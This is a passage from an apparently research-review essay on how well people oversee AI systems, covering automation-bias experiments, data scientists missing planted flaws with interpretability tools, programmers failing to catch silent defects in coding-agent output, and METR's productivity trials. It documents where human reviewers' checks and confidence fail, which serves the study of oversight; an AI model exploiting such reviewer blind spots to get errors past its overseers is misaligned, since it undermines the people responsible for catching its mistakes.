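The law-school experiments related AI literacy to overestimation with correlations, which describe straight lines and so can't show a relation in which a little knowledge of AI does harm and a lot does good. Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, proposed such a relation, with reliance on AI forming an upside-down U when plotted against knowledge of it. On their account, people who know nothing about AI are wary of it, people who know a little rely on it too heavily, and people who know a lot rely on it about as much as it deserves.

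The idea comes from Sanchez and Dunning's research on the "beginner's bubble", in which people who have learnt a little about a subject become overconfident in what they know, then lose some of that confidence as they learn more. If the same happens with AI, a short introductory course could leave overseers worse at their job than no course would.

### Ten aircraft and a second opinion

Horowitz and Kahn tested the idea on roughly 1,000 adults in each of nine countries (Australia, Britain, China, France, Japan, Russia, South Korea, Sweden and the United States). Participants had to decide from the shape of an aircraft's wings and tail whether it belonged to their own country's military or an adversary's. They did five practice rounds with feedback, then ten rounds in which they had only 7 or 10 seconds and could see only part of the aircraft.

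After most of their first answers, participants received advice from an AI algorithm or a human analyst and could then change their answer. Some participants read that the adviser had "undergone extensive testing and training", while others read that it was still being tested and trained. The advice was randomly right or wrong.

Participants also received an AI background score between 0 and 1, based on their answers to a set of questions. "Familiarity" made up two-fifths of the score and meant only that a person had heard or read about AI, for instance from friends or in the news. "Experience" made up another two-fifths and combined some programming with having used particular applications and recognised them as AI. Knowledge, measured with two quiz questions, made up the last fifth. Horowitz and Kahn gave it the smallest weight because the questions were so hard that only 25 of 9,016 people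 got both right.

The index therefore combines factors that matter separately for oversight. Someone can score well by reading the news and having taken a programming class. The index doesn't measure how often or how long a person has used AI tools.

### The far end of the curve

Participants switched their answers in 23% of the rounds with advice. The table shows a statistical model's estimates of how likely they were to switch after AI advice, holding age, education, country and several other things constant.

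| AI background | At the lowest score | At the peak | At the highest score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiarity | 19% | 29% | 22% |
| Knowledge | 22% | 25% | 16% |
| Experience | 20% | 25% | 18% |
| Whole index | 20% | 25% | 16% |

All four curves rise and then fall, as Horowitz and Kahn predicted, but the changes are modest. The largest rise is in the curve for familiarity, which involves neither understanding nor using AI. People who have merely heard a lot about AI may be more willing to take its advice.

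The evidence for the fall is weaker than the table suggests. The model for the whole index adds 1.289*x* − 1.547*x*² to the log-odds of switching for a person with score *x*. This expression peaks at a score of about 0.42 and returns to zero, its value at a score of 0, by 0.83. The table's 16% is the prediction for a perfect score of 1, but the highest score in the summary statistics is 0.86, for which the formula gives about 19%. So the model predicts that the participants with the most AI background deferred to the AI about as often as those with none.

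Few participants scored near the high end of the scale. Three-quarters scored about 0.31 or less, where the fitted curve is still rising. A formula with a squared term also has to turn down somewhere, even if the true relation rises and then levels off. Horowitz and Kahn's unadjusted averages provide some separate evidence of a fall, since switching peaks near the average score of 0.22 and declines above 0.31, but the model puts the turn in a different place. A small bend seems likely, but any estimate of how much people with a great deal of AI knowledge defer to an AI is close to a guess.

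It is also unclear whether the bend in the curves has anything to do with AI, because Horowitz and Kahn fitted them only to rounds with advice from the algorithm. People with a moderate AI background might be equally ready to follow a human analyst, just as high scorers on a literacy scale might overrate themselves on everything. When the adviser was described as extensively trained, participants switched most often when that adviser was human.

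### Deferring at the right moments

Switching to the AI's answer is deference, which is a mistake only when the advice is wrong. Suppose two people each give the right first answer in 70 of 100 rounds, and the AI is right half the time whatever they say. Its advice will contradict a wrong first answer in 15 rounds and a right one in 35. Both people switch 16 times. The first switches in all 15 rounds where the AI correctly contradicts her and in one where she was right, so she finishes with 84 right answers. The second switches only in rounds where his first answer was right, so he finishes with 54. Under the hypothesis, the 16% switching rate would be a sign of appropriate reliance for both of them.

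Following the advice was also often sensible. During practice, participants identified an average of 2.65 out of 5 aircraft correctly, barely better than chance, so they had good reason to listen to an adviser with extensive training. Nothing in the description indicated that the advice was right only about half the time. In the harder rounds, one of the distinguishing features could also be completely hidden in the picture, so participants could not check the advice themselves.

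Horowitz and Kahn's main models pool right and wrong advice, but an appendix separates the two. Among people who had done badly in practice, the share of switches that led to the right answer rose from about 50% for those with little AI background to nearly 70% for those with the most. This is better evidence for the hopeful prediction than the curve itself, because it suggests that AI background helped people choose when to defer. It still depends on the small number of people with high scores for AI background.

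Skill in the task mattered at least as much as AI background. Participants who got every practice aircraft right switched answers after AI advice 18% of the time, while those who got none right switched more than 25% of the time. Horowitz and Kahn call the practice score "self-confidence" because participants had seen how well they did, but they never asked participants how confident they were. Someone who kept a right answer may have been certain or guessing, so the experiment can't show whether AI background makes people better or worse judges of their own accuracy.

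### The same task at West Point

In a follow-up, *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) gave the aircraft task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy. They compared the cadets, who knew more about AI and were better at the task, with 702 participants from the first experiment who had been to university and were no older than 25. On a revised index that gives knowledge, familiarity and experience equal weight, the cadets averaged 0.41 and the public 0.25. Fourteen per cent of the cadets got both quiz questions right.

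This time the researchers isolated wrong advice, using only the easier rounds, where a careful look at the aircraft was enough to find the right answer. When the AI was wrong, the estimated chance that a person would switch to its answer was 8% for cadets and 18% for the public. Cadets also switched almost twice as often when they had read that the AI was extensively tested as when they had read that it was still in testing. This description made hardly any difference to the matched public.

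Something other than measured AI background seems to explain most of the difference between the cadets and the public. The estimates of 8% and 18% come from a model that adjusts for AI background, attitudes to AI, practice score, age and sex. In that model, AI background had no detectable relation to following wrong advice, and the gap between the two groups remained. The model allows only for a straight-line effect of AI background, so it could miss one that rises and then falls.

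Kahn and colleagues think military training in high-stakes decisions may be responsible, but say they can't prove it. Differences in skill or timing could also explain the result. The cadets got 77% of the practice aircraft right, compared with 52% for the public, and five rounds are too few to adjust for skill properly. The public took part in 2022 and the cadets in 2025, and a lot of news about AI's mistakes came out in between.

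Kahn and colleagues describe the cadets as "further along the curve" towards good calibration. However, a score of 0.41 is almost exactly at the peak of the curve from the first experiment, where the curve predicts the most deference. The comparison is rough because the two indexes use different weights, but the cadets' results are at best weak support for an upside-down U.

The follow-up's other main result is that both groups rejected right advice in about 45% of rounds, far more often than they followed wrong advice. This figure is probably misleading as evidence that people distrust AI much more than they overtrust it. The public's total of 1,592 rounds is about the number of *all* their easier rounds with AI advice, so the "rejections" seem to include every case in which a person's first answer already agreed with the right advice.

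### Data scientists and planted errors

Even the best-informed people in these experiments had shown their knowledge only by answering two quiz questions and saying that they could program. Professionals who build models know far more, but they may also defer too much to machine advice. In *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita (2024) use incidents with Tesla's Autopilot, airliners and air-defence systems to warn that automation bias can lead "otherwise knowledgeable users" into obvious errors.

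In *Interpreting Interpretability* (2020), Kaur, Nori and colleagues studied how data scientists use interpretability tools, software meant to show why a machine-learning model makes its predictions. Each participant used one of two tools. One was a type of model simple enough to draw as a separate curve for each input, such as age. The other, SHAP, divides the credit for a more complicated model's predictions among the inputs. Data scientists use such tools to check models before deployment, which is a form of human oversight.

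The researchers first watched 11 data scientists at a large technology company examine a model that used census records to predict whether a person earned more than $50,000. They had built six problems into the exercise, several of them seeded errors, which are flaws planted to test whether a reviewer finds them. For example, they had replaced the ages of a tenth of the high earners with 38, the average age in the data. The tool's chart then showed a spike at 38, as if people of that age were much better paid.

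Participants noticed about 2.5 of the six problems on average, even though the researchers gave credit for any sign of confusion or suspicion. Only four of the 11 questioned the spike. One participant saw it and said they didn't know the reason for it, but concluded that it "makes sense" because the chart clearly showed it. Participants rated their confidence that they understood the charts at 5.6 out of 7. High confidence alongside so many missed problems is a bad sign, but a rating out of 7 isn't a probability, so it can't be used to calculate how much they overestimated their understanding.

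Kaur and colleagues then surveyed 197 people with machine-learning experience, using the same data. About two-thirds rated the flawed model as ready for use. Fewer than 6% could correctly explain what the score on any of the charts meant. The researchers had also scrambled the charts shown to about half of the participants, so that the inputs with the least influence on the model appeared to have the most. These participants had less confidence in the model than the others did, but no less confidence in the charts' explanations of it. They were also about as willing to deploy it.

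Within the survey, people with more machine-learning experience did better, even though the results so far seem to fit the pessimistic prediction. They read the charts more accurately, had less confidence that the model and the explanations were reasonable, and were less inclined to deploy the model. Doubt was the right response to this model, but the correlations between experience and confidence are weak (−.27 for the model and −.17 for the explanations), and the researchers hadn't planned these analyses in advance.

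In the survey, participants who were more confident that they understood the charts also did better on four questions about what the charts showed, with a correlation of .49, which is respectable for such a short test. The correlation compares participants with one another, so it doesn't show whether they knew which of their own answers were wrong. Even a data scientist who reads the spike at 38 correctly, and is rightly confident of having done so, can still fail to ask why it is there.

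### Tools that make practitioners less accurate

The survey couldn't show whether the tools had caused the poor judgement, because every participant had a tool. *Interpretability Gone Bad* (Kaur, Conrad and colleagues, 2024) reports an experiment with 119 machine-learning practitioners that added a control group. Some participants examined the census model with ready-made charts, and others used interactive dashboards from Microsoft or Google. The control group had to find or write the code for most explanations themselves, with a few hints.

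Many of the questions amounted to predicting the model's behaviour. In the researchers' example, a model predicts who survived the sinking of the *Titanic*, and the question is what change would reverse its prediction that a 37-year-old first-class passenger survived. Cutting her fare from about $50 to $10 would work. Raising her age to 70 would leave the prediction unchanged, because being in first class outweighs age. A practitioner who reasons from what seems likely in the world, without checking how the model uses its inputs, will choose the age, since older passengers were less likely to survive.

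Practitioners with ready-made charts spent about a fifth as much time on the task as the control group, and their answers were 17% less accurate. Interactive tools, which the researchers had expected to make people think harder, also led to less accurate answers and took more mental effort. Kaur and colleagues put this down to "satisficing", or settling for an answer that seems good enough instead of looking further.

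Neither previous work with machine learning nor a better grasp of the tools seemed to stop people in this experiment from settling too early. Lower confidence and greater scepticism tended to go with accurate answers. The .49 correlation in the earlier survey seems to point the other way, but the survey questions asked what a chart showed, while the later ones asked what was true of the data and the model. Differences between the groups could also explain part of the pattern. People who have to write their own code probably find the work harder, feel less sure of themselves and learn more about the model.

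Both studies by Kaur and colleagues used small models trained on tables of data. Language models are much harder to explain with a few charts, and their supervisors use different tools. These supervisors are probably still tempted to stop checking once they have a clear picture, but the studies' figures can't be assumed to hold for them.

### Students who trusted unlabelled numbers

Neither study by Kaur and colleagues included people without AI knowledge. Ehsan, Passi and colleagues (2024) compared people with and without it in *The Who in XAI* (XAI stands for explainable AI). They recruited 96 undergraduates from an AI course at an American university and 83 people online who reported no knowledge of AI or programming. The groups were similar in age and education. The students had to score at least 4 out of 5 on a test of computing and AI, so the study did not rely on their own reports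 of what they knew.

Participants watched three robots cross a field of rolling boulders and a river of lava to fetch food for stranded space explorers. All three made the same moves and differed only in how they explained them. The first gave a reason for each move in ordinary language. The second just announced each move. The third displayed a row of unlabelled numbers, the values the program had assigned to the available moves. Participants ranked the robots on confidence in their ability, intelligence, understandability, friendliness and whether they deserved a second chance after failing.

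Both groups liked the robot that gave reasons, but they disagreed about the other two. The odds of ranking the numerical robot higher were about twice as great for students as for people without AI knowledge. The students found this robot harder to understand than the one that announced its moves, but thought it more intelligent. One said mathematics had "an aura of intelligence", and others expected the numbers to help with debugging even though they didn't know what the numbers meant. Some people without AI knowledge were also impressed, but because they took their inability to follow the numbers as proof that the robot was clever.

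Ehsan and colleagues call this "unwarranted faith in numbers" and say that the students were more prone to it. That criticism is only partly fair, because the numbers did contain information. The robot always chose the move with the highest value, and a few students worked this out. Someone who has studied such programs is right to think that the numbers could be useful in a way that "I will move right" is not. But the numbers couldn't show why the program preferred one move to another, and many students gave the robot credit without understanding them.

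The rankings are also a limited measure of trust, because participants had to order the robots even if they saw no difference between them, and never had to decide whether to rely on one. On intelligence, the groups differed because the students gave a low ranking to the robot that only announced its moves; they didn't rank the numerical robot significantly higher than the other group did. Third-year undergraduates may also be closer to the "beginner's bubble" than to professional expertise, in which case the results could support Horowitz and Kahn's hypothesis.

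### Less trust, but still too much

The finding that the best-informed people defer less to AI seems at odds with data scientists approving a broken model. Part of the conflict disappears because knowledge can reduce trust without reducing it enough. In the 2020 survey, experienced participants were more doubtful, yet most participants would still have deployed the model. Horowitz and Kahn's index couldn't have detected excess trust, because their experiment has no benchmark for how much deference is right.

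Knowledge of AI may also change what people defer to. Participants in the aircraft experiment had to decide whether to believe a machine's verdict, while the data scientists had to decide whether to believe a tool for checking a machine. Several data scientists trusted the tool because it was popular and publicly available, and the students were drawn to a display that looked like their coursework. An AI researcher might therefore distrust a chatbot's advice yet accept a dashboard meant to explain the chatbot. For an overseer, trusting the dashboard is more dangerous, because no later check is likely to catch the mistake.

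The 2024 experiment is harder to fit to the curve. If experience protects people, it should have helped practitioners who were using the tools, but apparently it didn't. Perhaps everyone in the experiment already knew enough that more experience made no difference. Or perhaps knowledge helps only people who use it, and the ready-made charts gave practitioners little reason to. The second explanation fits Parasuraman and Manzey's view that automation bias is largely a matter of attention. The control group, drawn from the same pool of practitioners, gave better answers after spending about five times as long on the task as the people with ready-made charts.

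## Programmers checking the work of a coding agent

Programming is a good subject for comparing domain skill with tool experience because researchers can plant a bug and then determine, with little room for argument, whether the reviewer found it. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) planted bugs in an agent's code. Better programmers fixed more of them, but people with more experience of agents fixed no more than anyone else. Most participants were confident whether or not a bug remained.

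The researchers began by interviewing 12 regular users of AI, several of whom realised only afterwards that they had stopped checking its output. One recalled that seeing a chatbot cite a non-existent article "snapped me out of it". Others knowingly skipped checks on work that mattered little to them, which isn't a failure of self-assessment. The experiment that followed could detect lapses that people don't notice.

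### Code that fails silently

The 36 participants, aged 19 to 35, each completed six short Python tasks, such as adding up members' charges or working out which classes overlap. An AI agent wrote the code into the file. Participants could read and edit it, run it on their own examples, or ask the agent about it. Before they could hand in their work, their code had to pass automatic checks whose contents they couldn't see. The instructions warned that the checks covered only basic functionality and didn't guarantee that the code met every requirement.

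Each participant did two rounds of three tasks. In each round, the agent's code was correct on one task, silently defective on another and visibly failing on the third. Silently defective code was wrong but passed the checks. Visibly failing code failed the checks, and a comment exposed the problem. Between rounds, participants saw how their first three solutions had turned out.

Dissanayake and colleagues distinguish three kinds of oversight. Perceived oversight is how carefully and successfully a person thinks they evaluated the agent's work. After each task, participants rated from 1 to 5 how confident they were that the solution met all the requirements and how thoroughly they had checked it. Behavioural oversight is what a person visibly does to get evidence beyond the agent's first output, such as rereading the requirements, running extra tests or questioning the agent. Effective oversight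 is whether the person found and fixed the planted defect. An overseer is well calibrated if their perceived oversight matches their effective oversight.

### Programming skill and experience with agents

Participants rated their own skill in Python. The 6 beginners fixed 16.7% of the silent defects, the 23 intermediate programmers 39.1% and the 7 advanced programmers 57.1%. The correlation between skill and success was .34 (p = .041). Experience with agentic tools, also self-reported, had no detectable relation to success (p > .48), though 36 people are too few to rule out a modest one. Participants who often handed multi-step tasks to AI weren't more thorough either.

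The skill result is less certain than the percentages suggest, because each person faced only two silent defects. The percentages represent roughly 2 of 12, 18 of 46 and 8 of 14 defects. If the advanced programmers had missed three more, they would have done no better than the intermediate ones. The self-ratings of skill may also be inaccurate, since teachers' ratings of their own AI knowledge matched their test scores poorly. But "can you write complex programs comfortably?" is probably easier to answer accurately than a question about understanding machine learning, because programmers regularly find out whether their programs work.

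Dissanayake and colleagues report that less experienced participants were not correspondingly less confident, but they don't give confidence ratings for each skill group. If beginners and advanced programmers were about equally sure of their solutions, the beginners overestimated themselves much more, because the share of defects they fixed was less than a third of the advanced programmers' share. That would match the pattern Kruger and Dunning described. It would not fit the idea that people who know the most about AI overestimate their own work the most, although the experiment didn't test knowledge of how AI works.

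### Confidence in code that was still wrong

Participants failed to fix 43 of the 71 silent defects with a recorded outcome. In 34 of those 43 cases (79%), they rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5. Their average confidence across the two rounds combined was about 4.25 for the defects they fixed and 4.05 for the ones they didn't. A team that used these ratings to choose which solutions to recheck would do little better than picking at random.

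Confidence was almost as poor a guide to which tasks were hard. In the hardest task, the agent's code merged two classes in the same room if one began exactly when the other ended, because it used "less than or equal to" instead of "less than". Only 1 of 12 people fixed this defect, yet average confidence across all 12 was 4.1, compared with 4.5 on the easiest task, where 9 of 12 fixed the defect.

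Time was a better sign of whether participants had caught the defect. They spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they caught it and 5.8 on tasks where they missed it. Part of that difference must come from the time needed to fix the defect after finding it. But people who fixed the defect also spent more of their time not typing (62% against 43%), which suggests that they were reading or thinking. A manager who judged oversight by how busy the reviewer looked could easily rate failed reviews above successful ones. Eye movements and heart rate didn't reliably separate the two.

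### A refund that the code ignored

In the easiest task, participants asked the agent for a function that totals each member's charges. The function was supposed to add approved charges, subtract refunds and ignore cancelled charges. The silent defect was that the agent's code ignored refunds too.

Suppose a member pays $40 and then gets a $40 refund. The total should be zero, but this code gives $40. Rerunning the task's example or telling the agent to check its work might not reveal the problem. A test with a cancelled charge would miss it, because the code handles cancellations correctly. The participant has to either test a refund, see that the total is wrong, correct the code and test it again, or spot the mistake by reading the code.

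Dissanayake and colleagues traced how far participants got in all 71 cases across the six tasks. Participants went beyond the compulsory checks in 65 cases, and in 35 they produced evidence that could reveal the defect. They recognised the defect in 30 of those 35 cases and fixed it in 26. They fixed the defect in two more cases without a targeted test.

| How the case ended | Cases |
|---|---|
| Relied on the compulsory checks alone | 6 |
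| Made only generic checks, such as rerunning the example | 23 |
| Tested a plausible risk, but not the faulty part | 5 |
| Produced revealing evidence but didn't recognise the defect | 5 |
| Recognised the defect but didn't fix it | 4 |
| Fixed the defect | 28 |

In 34 of the 43 failures, then, the participant never had evidence of a defect in front of them. This helps explain the high confidence, since most had done something that felt like checking and nothing had gone wrong. But a test supports a verdict only if the result would probably have been different had the code been faulty. The supplied example gives the right result whether or not the code handles refunds, so rerunning it should not change a reviewer's confidence. To see that, she has to know what the test covers and what else could break, which people tend to learn from programming and may learn rather little of from months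 of giving instructions to an agent.

Some participants delegated this step too. One copied the task's instructions to the agent and asked it to handle edge cases, the unusual inputs on which programs often fail. Another had it write the tests and then ran them, which can work if the person understands what the tests cover. Another participant noticed that the supplied example didn't test whether the code treated capital and small letters the same, tested that, and saw the code fail.

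### Better results, same confidence

Participants fixed 27.8% of the silent defects in the first round and 51.4% in the second, after seeing their results. They did extra checks about equally often in both rounds (about 92% and 91% of cases), but the checks were more often useful in the second. The share of cases with revealing evidence rose from 42% to 57%, though this could be due to chance. The share in which participants recognised the defect rose from 31% to 54%, which is probably not due to chance.

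Average confidence barely moved, from 4.17 to 4.09, and Dissanayake and colleagues conclude that there is no evidence of better calibration. That seems slightly harsh, because if success nearly doubled while confidence stayed the same, participants must have overestimated themselves by less in the second round. Discrimination didn't clearly improve. Confidence was 0.18 points higher for fixed defects than for unfixed ones in the first round and 0.28 points higher in the second, a tiny difference on a five-point scale.

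It's also hard to say how much of the improvement came from the feedback, because every participant received it and there was no comparison group that only practiced. One participant said that an unexpected failure "made me think there might be a trap in the questions". That was a good inference in an experiment where a third of the agent's solutions were silently wrong, but the suspicion might not last through a month of ordinary work.

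### More thorough than usual

Participants' ratings of their own thoroughness were more informative than their confidence, but only when comparing tasks done by the same person. Participants rated themselves higher on tasks where they had spent longer or run the code more often than usual. The ratings weren't useful for comparing different people, because someone who usually gives themselves a 5 hasn't necessarily checked more than someone who usually gives themselves a 3.

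Sixteen participants fixed one silent defect and missed the other. On average, they rated themselves 0.93 points more thorough on the task where they succeeded. Of the 15 whose ratings the paper breaks down, ten rated the successful task higher, four rated both tasks the same, and one rated the successful task lower. Counting each tie as half, as the AUC does, gives 12 out of 15, or 0.8. This is well above the AUC of about 0.62 in the law-school experiments, but it comes from a very small and selected group.

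However, participants gave the rating at the end, when those who had found a bug already knew they had. Finding a bug is good evidence of having checked thoroughly, so success may have raised the rating. To be useful as a warning, the rating would have to be informative for people who have found nothing and need to decide whether that is evidence that the code has no bugs. Even so, asking reviewers "Did you check this less carefully than you usually do?" still seems better than asking "How confident are you?"

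### A visible failure soon wears off

When a silent defect came immediately after a visible failure, participants fixed it in 12 of 24 cases (50%). When a task with correct code came in between, they fixed it in 1 of 11 (9%). The obvious explanation is that the failure made them more careful, but a single success was enough to restore their trust.

The second figure comes from only six people, and the tasks differed in difficulty, although the gap remained when the researchers adjusted for that. The published counts also disagree by one, which matters with groups this small. Participants reportedly fixed 40% of the 35 silent defects that followed a visible failure, which would be 14, but 12 and 1 add up to 13. The researchers call the result suggestive, and overall, people were no better at finding silent defects after a visible failure than before one (40% against 39%).

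### Judging assertions without running anything

A larger experiment also found that programmers were confident in their wrong verdicts, but it found no benefit from skill. In *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions*, Kaufman, Murali and colleagues (2026) tested 86 Python programmers, about two-thirds of them professionals. An assertion is a line of code that states what should be true and raises an error if it isn't. Some researchers hope people will be able to review a few assertions about what a program should do instead of reading all of its code, but this works only if people can tell good assertions from bad ones.

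Each participant saw ten short functions, each with an assertion about its result, and judged whether the assertion was correct. Participants were right about 73.9% of the correct assertions but only 49.0% of the incorrect ones. Their average confidence was close to 4 out of 5 whether or not their verdict was right, and whether or not the assertion was correct.

One function returned the elements that two lists have in common, without duplicates. The incorrect assertion looked reasonable but left duplicates in. For the lists [1, 1, 2] and [1, 4], the right answer is a single 1, but the assertion required two. Only 10% of the people who saw this assertion rejected it, while 92% of those who saw the correct one accepted it.

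By a rough calculation, such reviewers would give little protection. Suppose an AI system writes 1,000 assertions, of which 50 are wrong. At the rates in the experiment, programmers would accept about 702 correct assertions and 25 wrong ones, and reject the other 248 correct ones. The share of wrong assertions would fall only from 5% to about 3.5%. Programmers might reject less when errors are rarer than in the experiment, but then they would probably miss more of the wrong assertions too.

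Kaufman and colleagues added plain-English comments to some of the assertions, but even correct comments didn't raise people's accuracy. Comments that left out part of what the assertion required made people more confident than no comment did (4.25 against 3.99). People were right 54% of the time with these incomplete comments and 63% of the time with no comment, though this difference in accuracy may be due to chance.

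The researchers found no evidence that participants' programming experience, Python expertise, practice in writing assertions or use of language models predicted their accuracy. These results agree with *Looks Fine to Me* on AI use but not on skill.

The difference between the tasks may explain the disagreement. In the agent experiment, programmers could run the code, and much of the skill was in thinking of the right test. In this study, participants had to judge a dense logical statement by reading it, which even experienced programmers seldom do. Of the ten people who later worked through examples aloud for the researchers, nine had programmed for more than five years, but only one had written many assertions. Domain skill may help only when it is quite specific to the material.

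One of the results may also be wrong. The skill effect in *Looks Fine to Me* is only just statistically significant, and Kaufman and colleagues' study had more than twice as many participants. But Kaufman and colleagues report their null result in a single sentence, without estimates, and don't say whether they looked at incorrect assertions separately. A skilled but suspicious reader might catch more incorrect assertions but also reject more correct ones, and overall accuracy would not show the difference. The assertions also came from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Newer models would make fewer mistakes and probably different ones, and it is unclear whether people would find those easier to spot.

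### Shortcuts of experienced users

Experiments with short tasks can't show how experts oversee agents in their own work. For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 developers, nearly all of whom used agents several times a week or more. Thirteen had programmed for at least seven years. Twelve worked at Microsoft, as the researchers did, so the group doesn't represent the profession well.

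Much of these developers' oversight took place before the agent wrote anything. They listed actions it must never take, drew up plans with it and divided the work into small pieces. They rarely watched it work, partly because the pieces were so small. The main effort came afterwards, in reviewing the result, and there they described shortcuts:

- They treated the agent's plan as a faithful account of what it had done.
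- They took passing tests as proof that the code was correct.
- They skimmed the code or the agent's summary and expected problems to stand out.
- They trusted the agent where they didn't know the subject themselves.

The last of these is the most worrying, because people check least where they are least able to notice a mistake. One developer had released a feature written in Go, a programming language they hadn't known a month earlier. They had reviewed every line and thought the lines "looked legit", but added, "I'm not a judge of Go, but it works." The developer used agents regularly at work and correctly recognized that they lacked the domain skill for this job, but released the feature anyway.

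Another developer gave the same prompt to two agents and felt safer when the answers were similar. Such agreement is weaker evidence of correctness than agreement between two independent people, because models trained on much the same material may make the same mistakes.

Dhanorkar and colleagues regard the shortcuts as necessary adaptations rather than laziness. They have a point, because nobody can read everything an agent produces and still save time by using it. But it is hard to know when a shortcut is safe. One interviewee suggested ignoring the code altogether if humans took full responsibility for the tests. That would be reasonable if the tests were excellent, but the compulsory checks in *Looks Fine to Me* were not, as participants had read in the instructions. The interviews can't show how often the shortcuts let errors through, because the researchers didn't inspect the code.

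### Who says they read the code

Latif, Raihan and colleagues (2026), in *Why Johnny Can't Vibe*, surveyed 116 people in Bangladesh who use AI coding assistants, most of them professional developers. Those with more years of programming said that they read generated code more carefully (a correlation of .27) and were less likely to let the AI's confident tone persuade them to accept it (−.26). The share who said they read every line thoroughly rose sharply after seven years' experience. It was between 10% and 13% among people with up to seven years, 50% (13 of 26) among those with 8 to 15 years, and 53% (8 of 15) among those with more than 15.

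All but one respondent had at some point accepted AI code that later turned out to contain a subtle bug. Those who said they read code carefully reported this less often (−.53). But both answers were self-reported, and people who see themselves as conscientious might report careful reading and few mistakes, as Latif and colleagues acknowledge. Some bias the other way is also likely, because people who never look closely may not discover the bugs they let through.

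They also watched 14 developers build a small application with their usual AI tools, then asked them to explain, fix or change part of it. Some went straight to the right file and others couldn't find it. The difference depended on whether they had written or deliberately read the code, not on their seniority. Two developers had typed almost nothing but were just as quick, because their teams had given the agent written instructions to follow a structure the two already knew. This suggests that reviewers have to learn each piece of code separately, and that long experience only makes this easier.

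The people skilled with AI tools were often not the ones skilled in programming. A developer with 14 years' experience said, "I can feel I don't have much AI literacy." Another said that junior developers take up AI faster but don't understand the edge cases, where the AI is weakest. If this is common, a company that picks its heaviest AI users to review agents' code may be picking people less able to find mistakes.

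Programmers sometimes approve code they don't trust. One junior developer in the study accepted output he doubted because discarding it would waste the money already spent on generating it, and he planned to fix any bugs later. His approvals were therefore a poor measure of his confidence in the code.

Experience seems to make people surer of their checking. *How Researchers Use and Verify AI Coding Assistants* (2026) reports a survey in which 513 researchers rated their confidence in judging whether an AI tool's output was correct. Those with more programming experience were somewhat more confident (.17), but their confidence in the tool itself was unrelated to experience (−.01). Experienced programmers described much the same ways of checking as everyone else, which casts a little doubt on their extra confidence. It may still be justified if they run the same kinds of test but choose better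 examples, as the successful participants in *Looks Fine to Me* did.

### Suspicion of AI code

Programmers say they are stricter with code written by an AI. Rahman, Alam and colleagues (2026), in *Plausible Is Not Enough*, surveyed 239 practitioners about pull requests, which are proposed changes to a shared program that need someone's approval. Of the respondents, 61% said they required more evidence when an AI had written the change. If they still had doubts, 44% would block a change by an AI, compared with 19% for a change by a human. More than half counted their own reasoning through the critical cases as sufficient evidence for AI code, compared with 29% for human code. Reasoning through those cases is the right instinct, since most participants in *Looks Fine to Me* failed to do it.

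Such caution may not affect actual decisions. In *The effect of complexity and provenance on code review decisions*, Singh, Sovrano and colleagues (2026) asked developers whether to accept a proposed revision labelled as written by either a human or an AI. According to Rahman and colleagues, the label had no statistically supported effect on the 385 participants' decisions, but participants were more likely to accept incorrect revisions when the code was more complex. *Habituation at the Gate* (2026) examined records of real reviews and found that reviewers approved agents' code more often as they gained experience reviewing it.

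The survey and the experiment measured different things, so they don't strictly contradict each other. A reviewer of a pull request can ask for more tests or question whoever submitted it, while Singh and colleagues' participants could only accept or reject a single revision. An earlier laboratory study of 28 students, which Rahman and colleagues also describe, found that those who knew the code came from a language model put more effort into some kinds of checking and performed better. But the effect of complexity is hard to reconcile with the idea that suspicion alone protects reviewers, because a reviewer who distrusts the author and can't follow the code still has to decide what to do with it.

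## What repeated use of AI tools does to self-assessment and checking

Comparing heavy and light users of AI at one point in time can't show whether using AI changed anyone, because the two groups may have differed from the start. Following the same people as they use the tools, or randomly assigning who uses them, gives better evidence. Few studies do either, and most of these measure only something related to an overseer's self-assessment, such as how much time people think AI saves them.

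### Developers who thought AI had made them faster

The best-known of these studies is a trial by METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do. In *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025), 16 programmers completed 246 real tasks on software projects they had worked on for an average of five years. Before each task, they predicted how long it would take with and without AI. A simulated coin flip then usually decided whether they could use AI. When they could, they mostly chose the code editor Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

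The developers expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and after the study they believed, on average, that it had cut it by 20%. They actually took 19% longer when they could use AI. The true slowdown could be anywhere from 2% to 39%, but even a 2% slowdown is far from the 20% reduction they believed they had achieved.

Their predictions for individual tasks correlated well with the time the tasks took (.64 with AI and .59 without), so they could tell which tasks would take longer. But they misjudged AI's overall effect on task times. This resembles good discrimination with poor calibration.

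They learned little from many hours with the tools, even though they recorded their own times, probably because they did each task only once and never saw how long it would have taken the other way. Similarly, an overseer who approves a change finds out how long the review took, but not what a more careful review would have found.

Knowing about AI didn't help people predict the result either. Becker and colleagues described the study to 54 machine-learning experts, who predicted a time saving of 38%, and to 34 economics experts, who predicted 39%. Both groups' predictions were less accurate than the developers'. But the experts were forecasting other people's work, so their errors are only weak evidence of how well AI experts judge their own.

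Previous experience with the tools made no clear difference to speed. The 44% of developers who had used Cursor before slowed down about as much as the rest, and leaving out each person's first eight tasks with AI hardly changed the result. The one developer who reported more than 50 hours of Cursor experience worked roughly 25% faster with AI. But a second developer later corrected their reported experience to over 100 hours, and including that person's tasks brings the estimated speed-up down to about zero. These comparisons measure actual speed, so they don't show whether experienced users misjudged their speed less than others did.

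The trial also measured time, not errors. Three-quarters of the developers said they read every line of AI-generated code, and nothing in the results suggests that they misjudged how well they had checked it. The trial does show that skilled people can use a tool for weeks on work they know well and still be wrong about whether it helps. METR (2025) considered "people are bad at estimating speedup from AI" a more robust lesson than the slowdown itself.

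### A slowdown that has probably gone

The slowdown was measured with the tools of early 2025. In August 2025, METR began a second experiment with 10 of the original developers and 47 new ones. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2026) explain why it went wrong in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design*. The returning developers took 18% less time with AI (confidence interval from 38% less to 9% more), and the new ones took 4% less (from 15% less to 9% more).

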